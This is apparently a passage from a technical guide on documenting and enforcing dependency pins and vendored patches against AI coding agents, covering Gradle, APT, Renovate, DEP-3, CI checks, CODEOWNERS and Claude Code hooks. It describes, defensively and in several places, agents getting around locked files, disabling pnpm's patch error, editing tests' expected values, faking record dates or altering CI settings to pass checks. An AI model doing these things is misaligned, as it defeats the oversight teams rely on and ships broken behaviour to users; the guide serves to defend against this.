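The added sentence would help in that case, but it could do harm when the file is right and the code is wrong. In all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right. Suppose instead that the rule about `lib` is still correct, but an earlier agent has raised the version to 1.5.0 unnoticed. An agent that gives existing code precedence would presumably accept 1.5.0. It should still report the inconsistency, which might be how the team first learns of the upgrade.

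### From these experiments to pins

The best-supported lesson for pins is that a specific prohibition in an instruction file is worth writing. Two of the three models that Lim and Neo tested had almost always got around the locked file before, but the prohibition stopped them. Kimi K3 still failed 13 times, so a team shouldn't rely on the rule alone if a mistake would do serious damage.

The rates in these experiments don't apply to pins. A read-only file stops the agent and produces an error, whereas an agent can change a pin with one command and may never learn that the pin mattered. Deleting a backup also looks more dangerous than raising a version number, which developers do routinely. Agents might therefore override pins more often than they delete backups, but they might also do it less often, because most tasks don't involve pins. The five papers don't show which is true.

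The experiments also don't compare an explanation, such as "1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly", with a bare prohibition. A bare prohibition has the same drawback as Oracle's exclusion patterns. An explanation lets the agent check whether the problem still applies before a later upgrade, but the agent might wrongly decide that it doesn't.

A test using pairs of repositories with the same pin, which only one of them still needs, could cover this too. The researchers could leave the pin unexplained, add a note that only states the rule, or add a note that gives the reason for the pin. That reason would be out of date in the repository that no longer needs the pin. They could put each note beside the version number in half the runs and in the instruction file in the other half.

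## Recording and enforcing the reason for a pin or a patch

A note explaining a pin helps only if the file format allows one and the agent reads it. Most manifests accept comments, and a few formats have a field for the reason, but package.json has neither. Few of these notes affect which version a tool installs, so a team that wants to enforce a pin must also limit the version or add a check.

### Comments beside the version

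The simplest way to record the reason for a pin is a comment on the line above the version. Comments start with `#` in pip's requirements files, TOML files such as pyproject.toml and Cargo.toml, and YAML files such as pnpm-workspace.yaml, and with `//` in Go's go.mod. Package managers generally skip comments, so only people and agents read them.

In Go, library authors can withdraw a bad release by adding a `retract` line to go.mod, and the `go` command can show the comment beside that line to developers who still use the release. Developers who want their project to avoid someone else's release add an `exclude` line instead, but the `go` command doesn't show that line's comment.

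A comment can disappear if a tool regenerates the file. Many Python teams list their direct dependencies in requirements.in and use pip-compile to produce requirements.txt, which gives an exact version of every package. Because pip-compile rewrites requirements.txt on each run, the reason for a pin belongs in requirements.in.

npm ignores top-level fields it doesn't recognise, so the usual workaround in package.json is to put notes in an extra field, which some developers name `"//"`. This fails inside `dependencies`, where npm treats every key as a package name and rejects `//` as invalid. A team can also keep its reasons in a separate document, but an agent editing package.json is unlikely to open that document unless an instruction file points to it.

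### Formats that also limit the version

In Gradle, a plain version number isn't a pin. Gradle treats `1.4.2` as a minimum and chooses something higher if another library asks for it. To hold the invented library `lib` below 1.5.0, a team has to write something like this:

```kotlin
implementation("shop:lib") {
    version {
        strictly("[1.4, 1.5[")
        prefer("1.4.2")
    }
    because("1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly, see issue 212")
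}
```

`strictly` excludes every version outside the range, even if a transitive dependency requires one. The reversed bracket excludes 1.5 itself. `prefer` selects 1.4.2 unless something else in the project requires another 1.4 release. The text in `because` doesn't affect the choice, but Gradle prints it in the `dependencyInsight` report, which explains why the project uses a particular version.

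If only one release is bad, the team could accept `[1.4, 2.0[` and add `reject("1.5.0")`. Gradle would then move to 1.5.1 as soon as it came out. That is convenient if 1.5.1 fixes the rounding, but otherwise the wrong prices return. `strictly` is safer when the library's maintainers changed the behaviour on purpose, since later releases will probably keep the change.

An agent can also cancel a `reject` by accident. According to Gradle's documentation, a `strictly` or `require` clears any `reject` declared earlier on the same dependency. Gradle also drops `reject` when it publishes a library's details in the formats used by Maven and Ivy, another Java tool. Developers who receive the library through those formats don't get the warning about the bad version.

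Gradle's *Smarter dependency downgrades* gives an example that pins the library Guava to 24.1, with the reason "Guava 25.0-jre removed APIs used by Folsom". The reason names the first bad version and the library that would break, Folsom, so an agent could check whether the project still uses Folsom and whether a newer Folsom works without the removed APIs.

APT, the package manager of Debian and related Linux systems, has a field for comments in the file where administrators set their preferences. An administrator could hold the programming language Perl at 5.32 like this:

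```
Explanation: 5.36 breaks the billing scripts, see issue 87
Package: perl
Pin: version 5.32*
Pin-Priority: 1001
```

The `Explanation` line is only for readers, but APT acts on the priority. At 1000 or above, it installs the pinned version even if that means a downgrade. If an agent installs Perl 5.36 by hand, the next ordinary upgrade should bring back 5.32, as long as a 5.32 package is still available. npm has no equivalent, because the command that raises a version also rewrites the manifest that pinned it. But APT also keeps applying a rule that everyone has forgotten, since according to its manual, "APT will not question the preferences".

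### Rules for update bots

Many teams write their reasons in the settings of the bot that proposes updates, perhaps because its proposals are what prompted them to decide. Renovate is one such bot. Renovate's *Configuration Options* explains two fields that together make a good record:

```json
{
  "packageRules": [
    {
      "description": "1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly, see issue 212",
      "matchPackageNames": ["lib"],
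      "allowedVersions": "<1.5.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

A team can record the reason for a pin in a `description` field, which Renovate allows in any part of its configuration, or in a comment in the file. To decide on updates case by case, the team can set `dependencyDashboardApproval`, which makes Renovate wait until somebody ticks a box before it opens a pull request. If two rules match the same library and set the same option, the later one takes precedence, so an agent that adds a broad rule at the bottom of the file can override a narrower one above it. Listing the paths of vendored files in `excludeCommitPaths` stops Renovate from committing changes to them.

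Dependabot's `ignore` rules are in a YAML file, so developers can give the reason for a rule in a comment. The comment in one of GitHub's examples, "Ignore patch updates for Node", only repeats what the rule does, and comments in real projects often do the same. Developers can also set some ignore conditions in a pull request comment, where an agent searching the repository won't find them. They can lift a condition without editing the file by reopening the pull request.

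None of these rules apply to an agent that edits the manifest directly. GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* describes the options as ways to customise how Dependabot monitors packages and creates pull requests, and `npm install lib@latest` involves neither Dependabot nor Renovate. Any limit that matters therefore also has to be in the manifest.

Tools that follow the same policy may not share its settings. By default, Renovate doesn't read the minimum release age set in a team's package manager. An experimental option, `minimumReleaseAgePackageManagerSync`, makes Renovate apply either its own waiting period or the package manager's, whichever is longer.

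### A complete record for a pinned version

Suppose the shop's prices are calculated in Python. Its pyproject.toml could hold the whole decision in a comment:

```toml
dependencies = [
    # Held:   lib 1.4.2
    # Reason: 1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly (10.005 becomes 10.00)
    # Link:   issue 212
    # Test:   tests/test_prices.py, test_half_cent_rounds_up
    # Lift:   when a newer release passes that test
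    # Owner:  payments team
    # Review: 2027-01-15
    "lib==1.4.2",
]
```

The reason includes an input and the wrong output, so anyone can reproduce the problem without reading the issue. The owner is a team because a single person might leave. The review date makes someone look again even if no one has touched the file.

If `lib` is a JavaScript library instead, the same record can go into an extra field in package.json:

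```json
{
  "dependencies": { "lib": "1.4.2" },
  "dependencyHolds": {
    "lib": {
      "held": "1.4.2",
      "reason": "1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly (10.005 becomes 10.00)",
      "link": "issue 212",
      "test": "test/prices.test.js, half a cent rounds up",
      "lift": "when a newer release passes that test",
      "owner": "payments team",
      "review": "2027-01-15"
    }
  }
}
```

`dependencyHolds` is an invented field, and npm ignores it. An agent that opens package.json will see it, but one that runs `npm install lib@latest` without opening the file won't. A line in AGENTS.md, such as "Read `dependencyHolds` in package.json before changing any dependency", covers that case without creating a second copy of the reason to keep up to date. If the project is a published npm package, the field will be public, so it shouldn't contain anything confidential.

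A script can read the field more reliably than the comment. Repeating the version under `held` lets the script report when an agent has raised the dependency's version without updating the record, because the two numbers will no longer match.

The test is the most valuable part of the record. Here it is for the Python shop, which has a function `final_price`:

```python
def test_half_cent_rounds_up():
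    # Reason for holding lib at 1.4.2, see issue 212.
    # Do not change the expected price to make an upgrade pass.
    assert final_price("10.005") == Decimal("10.01")
```

This test checks the price the customer pays, so the team can accept any version that works, or 1.5.0 if the agent finds a good workaround. A test that only checked for version 1.4.2 would also fail after an upgrade, but it would keep failing even after a later release fixed the rounding.

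### What patch records contain

A record for a local patch has to answer an extra question, which is whether upstream has the change or might accept it. Debian's developers apply many patches to other people's software and describe them in a format called DEP-3, as a header at the top of each patch file. The header must have a description, and either an author or an origin, such as a commit taken from upstream. Optional fields hold a link to the bug, the date of the last change, and two facts that help with a resync:

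- `Forwarded` shows whether somebody has sent the patch upstream. The value `not-needed` means that the patch makes sense only for this project.
- `Applied-Upstream` names the upstream version or commit that includes the change.

Upstream adopted the invented parser's buffer fix, so `Applied-Upstream: 2.6.0` shows that the patch can be dropped once the project upgrades to that release. The lower nesting limit would have `Forwarded: not-needed`, so whoever upgrades the parser should expect to reapply that change every time.

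Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, uses a `README.chromium` file for each third-party library. The file has fields for the version, licence and security importance, and a `Local Modifications` field where developers describe their changes in ordinary text. An agent can learn from this description what to look for, but no tool can rebuild the changes from it, and developers may leave some out.

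Mozilla's vendoring command, `mach vendor`, reads a file called moz.yaml, which identifies the upstream release and can list patch files. The command fetches the new release, replaces the old files except for the patch files, and applies the listed patches in order. An agent that uses this command keeps the patches even if it doesn't know about them, but downloading the release and copying it in by hand skips these steps.

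CycloneDX is a format for software bills of materials, which list the components of a finished product. Its `pedigree` section can name the version a component came from and list its patches, along with each patch's diff and the problems it resolves. This mostly helps people outside the project. A scanner that looks only at version numbers will report Lua 5.1.5 as vulnerable even if the project has patched the flaw. The pedigree lets the person reading the report check for the patch, but it doesn't restore a patch that has been lost.

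### Why a separate patch file is safer

When developers edit a vendored copy directly, the only current version of their change is in the edited lines. If they also store the change as a patch file outside the library's directory, a resync can start from the clean upstream release and apply the patch again. The difference shows in what happens with a new release:

| What upstream has done | Directly edited copy, overwritten | Clean release with stored patch |
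|---|---|---|
| Left the patched lines alone | The change is lost without an error | The patch applies |
| Rewritten the patched lines | The change is lost without an error | The patch fails and somebody has to adapt it |
| Adopted the change | Nothing is lost | The patch usually fails, and somebody can delete it |
| Moved the behaviour to another file | The change is lost without an error | The patch may apply but have no effect |

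The last case is the parser whose `MAX_DEPTH` line no longer controls anything, and only a test can reveal it. A stored patch is also no use if nobody applies it. Some projects commit the library with its patches already applied, so an agent can still overwrite the files and leave the patch sitting unused beside them. A short check catches this:

```
git apply --reverse --check --directory=third_party/parser patches/nesting-limit.patch
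```

The command tests whether Git could remove the patch from the current files, without removing it. Git can do so only if the patched lines are there. If they have been overwritten, the command reports an error, which CI can treat as a failed build.

For libraries that a package manager installs, JavaScript developers have three common tools. All of them save a developer's changes as a patch file and apply it to the downloaded package, so the library's code never has to be in the repository. They behave differently when an agent upgrades the library:

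| Tool | How it links the patch to a version | After an upgrade to another version |
|---|---|---|
| patch-package | The name of the patch file, such as `lib+1.4.2.patch` | Tries the patch anyway, then prints a warning or an error |
| `pnpm patch` | An entry for `lib@1.4.2` under `patchedDependencies` | Stops the install by default because nothing matches the entry |
| `yarn patch` | A special version entry in the project's settings, usually in package.json | Doesn't apply the patch if an ordinary version has replaced that entry |

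pnpm is the strictest of these, provided that the entry names an exact version. A developer can turn its error off with the setting `allowUnusedPatches`, and an agent trying to get past a failed install might do the same. With Yarn, raising the version and losing the patch can be a single edit to a single line. The long entry starting with `patch:` looks odd beside the ordinary version numbers, and an agent might tidy it away.

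patch-package has a weak point on developers' own machines. When a patch fails there, the tool prints an error but by default still exits as if it had succeeded, and only in CI does it exit with a failure code. An agent that checks only whether the command succeeded would miss the problem. The tool also usually runs from an install script, so it doesn't run at all if somebody installs with `--ignore-scripts` as a precaution against malware.

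Here is a full record for the nesting limit, with a DEP-3 header and the same information as the record for `lib`:

```
Description: Lower the nesting limit from 1000 to 200
 Our servers have small stacks and crash on deeper input (issue 340).
 Base version: parser 2.3.0.
 Test: tests/test_parser.py, test_201_levels_refused.
 Remove when the servers can handle 1000 levels.
 Owner: platform team. Review: 2027-01-15.
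Author: Platform team
Forwarded: not-needed
Last-Update: 2026-10-05

--- a/parser.c
+++ b/parser.c
@@ -11,3 +11,3 @@
 #include "parser.h"
-#define MAX_DEPTH 1000
+#define MAX_DEPTH 200
 #define MIN_BUFFER 64
```

DEP-3 has no fields for the test, the condition for removal or the review date, so they go in the description. The base version is included for the next three-way merge. Before dropping this patch, the project would have to check the servers, since upstream's release notes wouldn't show whether the patch is still needed.

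### From informing to enforcing

A record helps only if the agent reads it and acts on it. If losing a pin would cause serious problems, the team also needs checks that work even when the agent misses or ignores the record.

A strict install in CI is the easiest check to add, and it catches an agent that edits the manifest but forgets the lockfile. It still passes if the agent updates both files to match, so it does more to keep the lockfile in sync with the manifest than to enforce the team's decision to pin a version.

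The price test catches more because it fails whenever the wrong prices come back, no matter how the new version got in. But an agent can edit the test despite the comment in it, so a reviewer still has to check for changes to the expected prices.

A team can also make CI reject a changed pin unless the pull request changes the record too. For the shop's package.json, a script would:

1. Read `dependencyHolds` from the main branch, so that an agent can't escape the check by deleting the record.
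2. Compare the requirement in package.json and the locked version of each held library on the main branch with those in the pull request. A missing lockfile counts as a change.
3. Fail if either has changed while the record has stayed the same, and print the reason from the record.

An agent that raises `lib` without knowing about the pin would then see "1.5.0 rounds prices wrongly" in the build log while it can still revert the change. The check also covers a regenerated lockfile, which a check of the manifest alone would miss. An agent could still change the date in the record to pass the check. The script can't determine whether an upgrade is right, but it forces the agent to record the decision where a reviewer will see it.

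That reviewer should know something about the library. On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns paths to people, and a team can require approval from the owners before anybody merges a change to those paths:

```
/package.json          @shop/payments
/package-lock.json     @shop/payments
/test/prices.test.js   @shop/payments
/third_party/          @shop/platform
/patches/              @shop/platform
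/.github/              @shop/platform
```

The last line covers CODEOWNERS itself and the CI settings, because an agent that could change those freely could switch off the other checks. Requiring the payments team to approve every change to package.json will annoy people who only want to rename a script. A team could require approval only when the CI check finds that a pull request changes a held library, but a CODEOWNERS file alone can't do that.

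Some agents also let a team run a script before each action. In Claude Code this is called a PreToolUse hook, and the script can block the action and return the reason to the model. In the software release example in Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates*, the script allows releases to the development system, requires a person's confirmation for releases to the test system, and blocks releases to the live system unless somebody has approved a change ticket for that version. A team could treat dependencies similarly by allowing changes to ordinary libraries, requiring confirmation for changes to held ones, and blocking changes to `third_party` without an approved ticket.

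Whoever writes such a hook must decide what happens if it breaks. Anthropic's example sets `onFailure` to `block`, so Claude Code stops the release if the script can't start or takes too long. The example script can't start on Windows outside its Linux subsystem, so Claude Code blocks every release there. A hook also covers only the agents and computers where somebody has installed it, whereas the CI check applies to everyone's pull requests.

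### Reasons that need a policy check

Several reasons for holding a version back, including its licence, can be ignored without causing any functional test to fail. To enforce a decision about licences, the team needs a check that compares the licence of each exact version in the lockfile with the company's list of accepted licences. This check relies on what the library's publisher declared, and a vendored copy needs a scanner that reads the files themselves.

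A waiting period for new releases also needs a policy check, preferably in the package manager. CI can compare the release date of each changed version with the minimum age, but that check runs too late to protect the computer where the agent ran the install.

Other decisions depend on somebody's approval. A test can't capture the judgement of a client who must approve each visible change, or of a security team that wants to read every new version of a cryptography library. In these cases, the check can only verify that the right person approved this version.

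### A hook that enforces the opposite

The yul hook, described by the Swedish university KTH (2026) with results from July, addresses the opposite error, in which an agent writes an old version number because its model learned it in training. The hook is narrower than the tool Sharma and colleagues tested, which rejected any declaration that excluded the latest release. When Claude Code writes or edits a manifest, yul looks up each new or changed exact pin in the public registry. If the pin is outdated, yul blocks the edit and reports the current version so that the model can try again. It leaves version ranges and untouched dependencies alone, and if the lookup fails, it allows the edit.

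KTH ran 20 small prompts with and without the hook. The hook blocked something in nine. In eight others the agent wrote a version range, and in three it ran `npm install` from the command line, so the agent made no manifest edit for the hook to check. The hook also works in projects that already have dependencies. Four prompts started with an existing manifest, and the hook acted in the three where the agent edited that file.

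Some of the corrections crossed major versions. The agent had specified version 7.4 of a logging library and ended up with 9.0, and a testing library went from 5.10.3 to 6.1.2. Such jumps do no harm in a new project, which has no older code to break, but they might need real work in an existing one.

KTH describes no exemption for an old version that somebody chose on purpose. Going by its stated rules, and assuming that 1.5.0 is the newest release of `lib`, these would be the results for the shop:

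| What the agent does in the manifest | Response from yul |
|---|---|
| Adds another library and leaves `lib==1.4.2` alone | Doesn't check `lib` |
| Raises `lib==1.4.2` to `lib==1.5.0` | Allows it |
| Puts `lib==1.5.0` back to `lib==1.4.2` because the prices are wrong | Blocks it |
| Writes `lib>=1.4.2,<1.5.0` | Allows it |

So yul leaves an existing deliberate pin alone but doesn't protect it, and it gets in the way of an agent that is repairing a bad upgrade. A team that uses the hook can get around this by writing the pin as a range with an upper limit. KTH notes that yul didn't check such a limit when an agent wrote `pandas>=2.2,<3`, although pandas was already at 3.0.5. KTH treats this as a gap in the tool, but an upper limit is the only way a team with a regression can express its decision in the manifest without triggering the hook.

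yul would work better with `dependencyHolds` if it skipped any library with a current record there, giving a reason, an owner and a review date. It would still check new pins written from memory. An agent could invent a record to get past the hook, so the exemption should apply only to records already on the main branch.

Version-Sentinel, a Claude Code plugin by KSEGIT, blocks a version change until someone has looked up the latest version and logged the check. The agent can then try again. The plugin also has a command that audits all dependencies without blocking anything and lists outdated ones separately from those pinned intentionally. Requiring a logged check gives a project more freedom to use an old version than requiring the newest release does.

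The three `npm install` runs in KTH's test point to a limit of all hooks that watch for file edits. *Package Managers need global hooks* (captnemo.in, 2026) proposes that package managers run a user's own code before the various stages of their work. A rule about pinned versions would then apply whether a person, a bot or an agent started the install. The essay criticizes existing workarounds for depending on the registries' interfaces or on the exact form of each command, and it calls shell aliases (which replace one command with another) a very weak security boundary.

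### Stale records, effort and delayed fixes

The reason for a pin can stop applying while the record of it remains, and Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that agents will often follow the record anyway. A review date helps only if somebody acts on it. A scheduled CI job can automate part of the review by installing the newest `lib` once a month on a separate branch and running the price test. When the test passes, the job notifies the payments team, which can run the rest of the tests and remove the pin. Python's pytest supports this with a strict "expected failure" mark, which makes the run fail when a test unexpectedly passes.

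This doesn't work for licences or anything else that depends on a person's judgement. A person has to review those records, and a CI check could warn when the review date has passed. It should only warn, because failing builds would give agents a reason to move the date forward.

A team that pins every library doesn't have time to write a full record for each one. It needs full records only for the few libraries where a particular upgrade would do harm. For the rest, one sentence at the top of the manifest can explain the general policy, for example that the team pins everything to avoid surprises and welcomes tested upgrades as long as the new version is also pinned exactly. The best time to write a full record is when somebody reverts a bad upgrade, because that person has just found the cause. An agent can draft records for older pins from commit messages and issues, but where it finds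 no reason it should leave the field blank for a person to fill in, since a plausible guess would be worse than no reason.

The most worrying objection is that a check might delay an urgent security fix. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in `lib` 1.4.2, the fix is only in 1.5.0, and the payments team is asleep. The team should decide beforehand who else may approve the upgrade, and name enough people that somebody is usually available. The record can also save time, because the engineer on duty would otherwise have to choose between a known flaw and an unknown risk. They can see from the record that the upgrade will round some prices wrongly, which the shop might tolerate for a day, and they can consider backporting the fix to 1.4.2 as a local patch.

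Enforcement can also keep a security fix in place. Gradle's documentation includes a rule that keeps the logging library Log4j between 2.17.1 and 2.18 because earlier versions are vulnerable, and the rule's `because` text gives the vulnerability's number. If an agent adds a library that requires an older Log4j, Gradle still selects a safe version. But the rule's upper limit will eventually block a fix that appears only in 2.18 or later, and the `because` text doesn't explain that limit.
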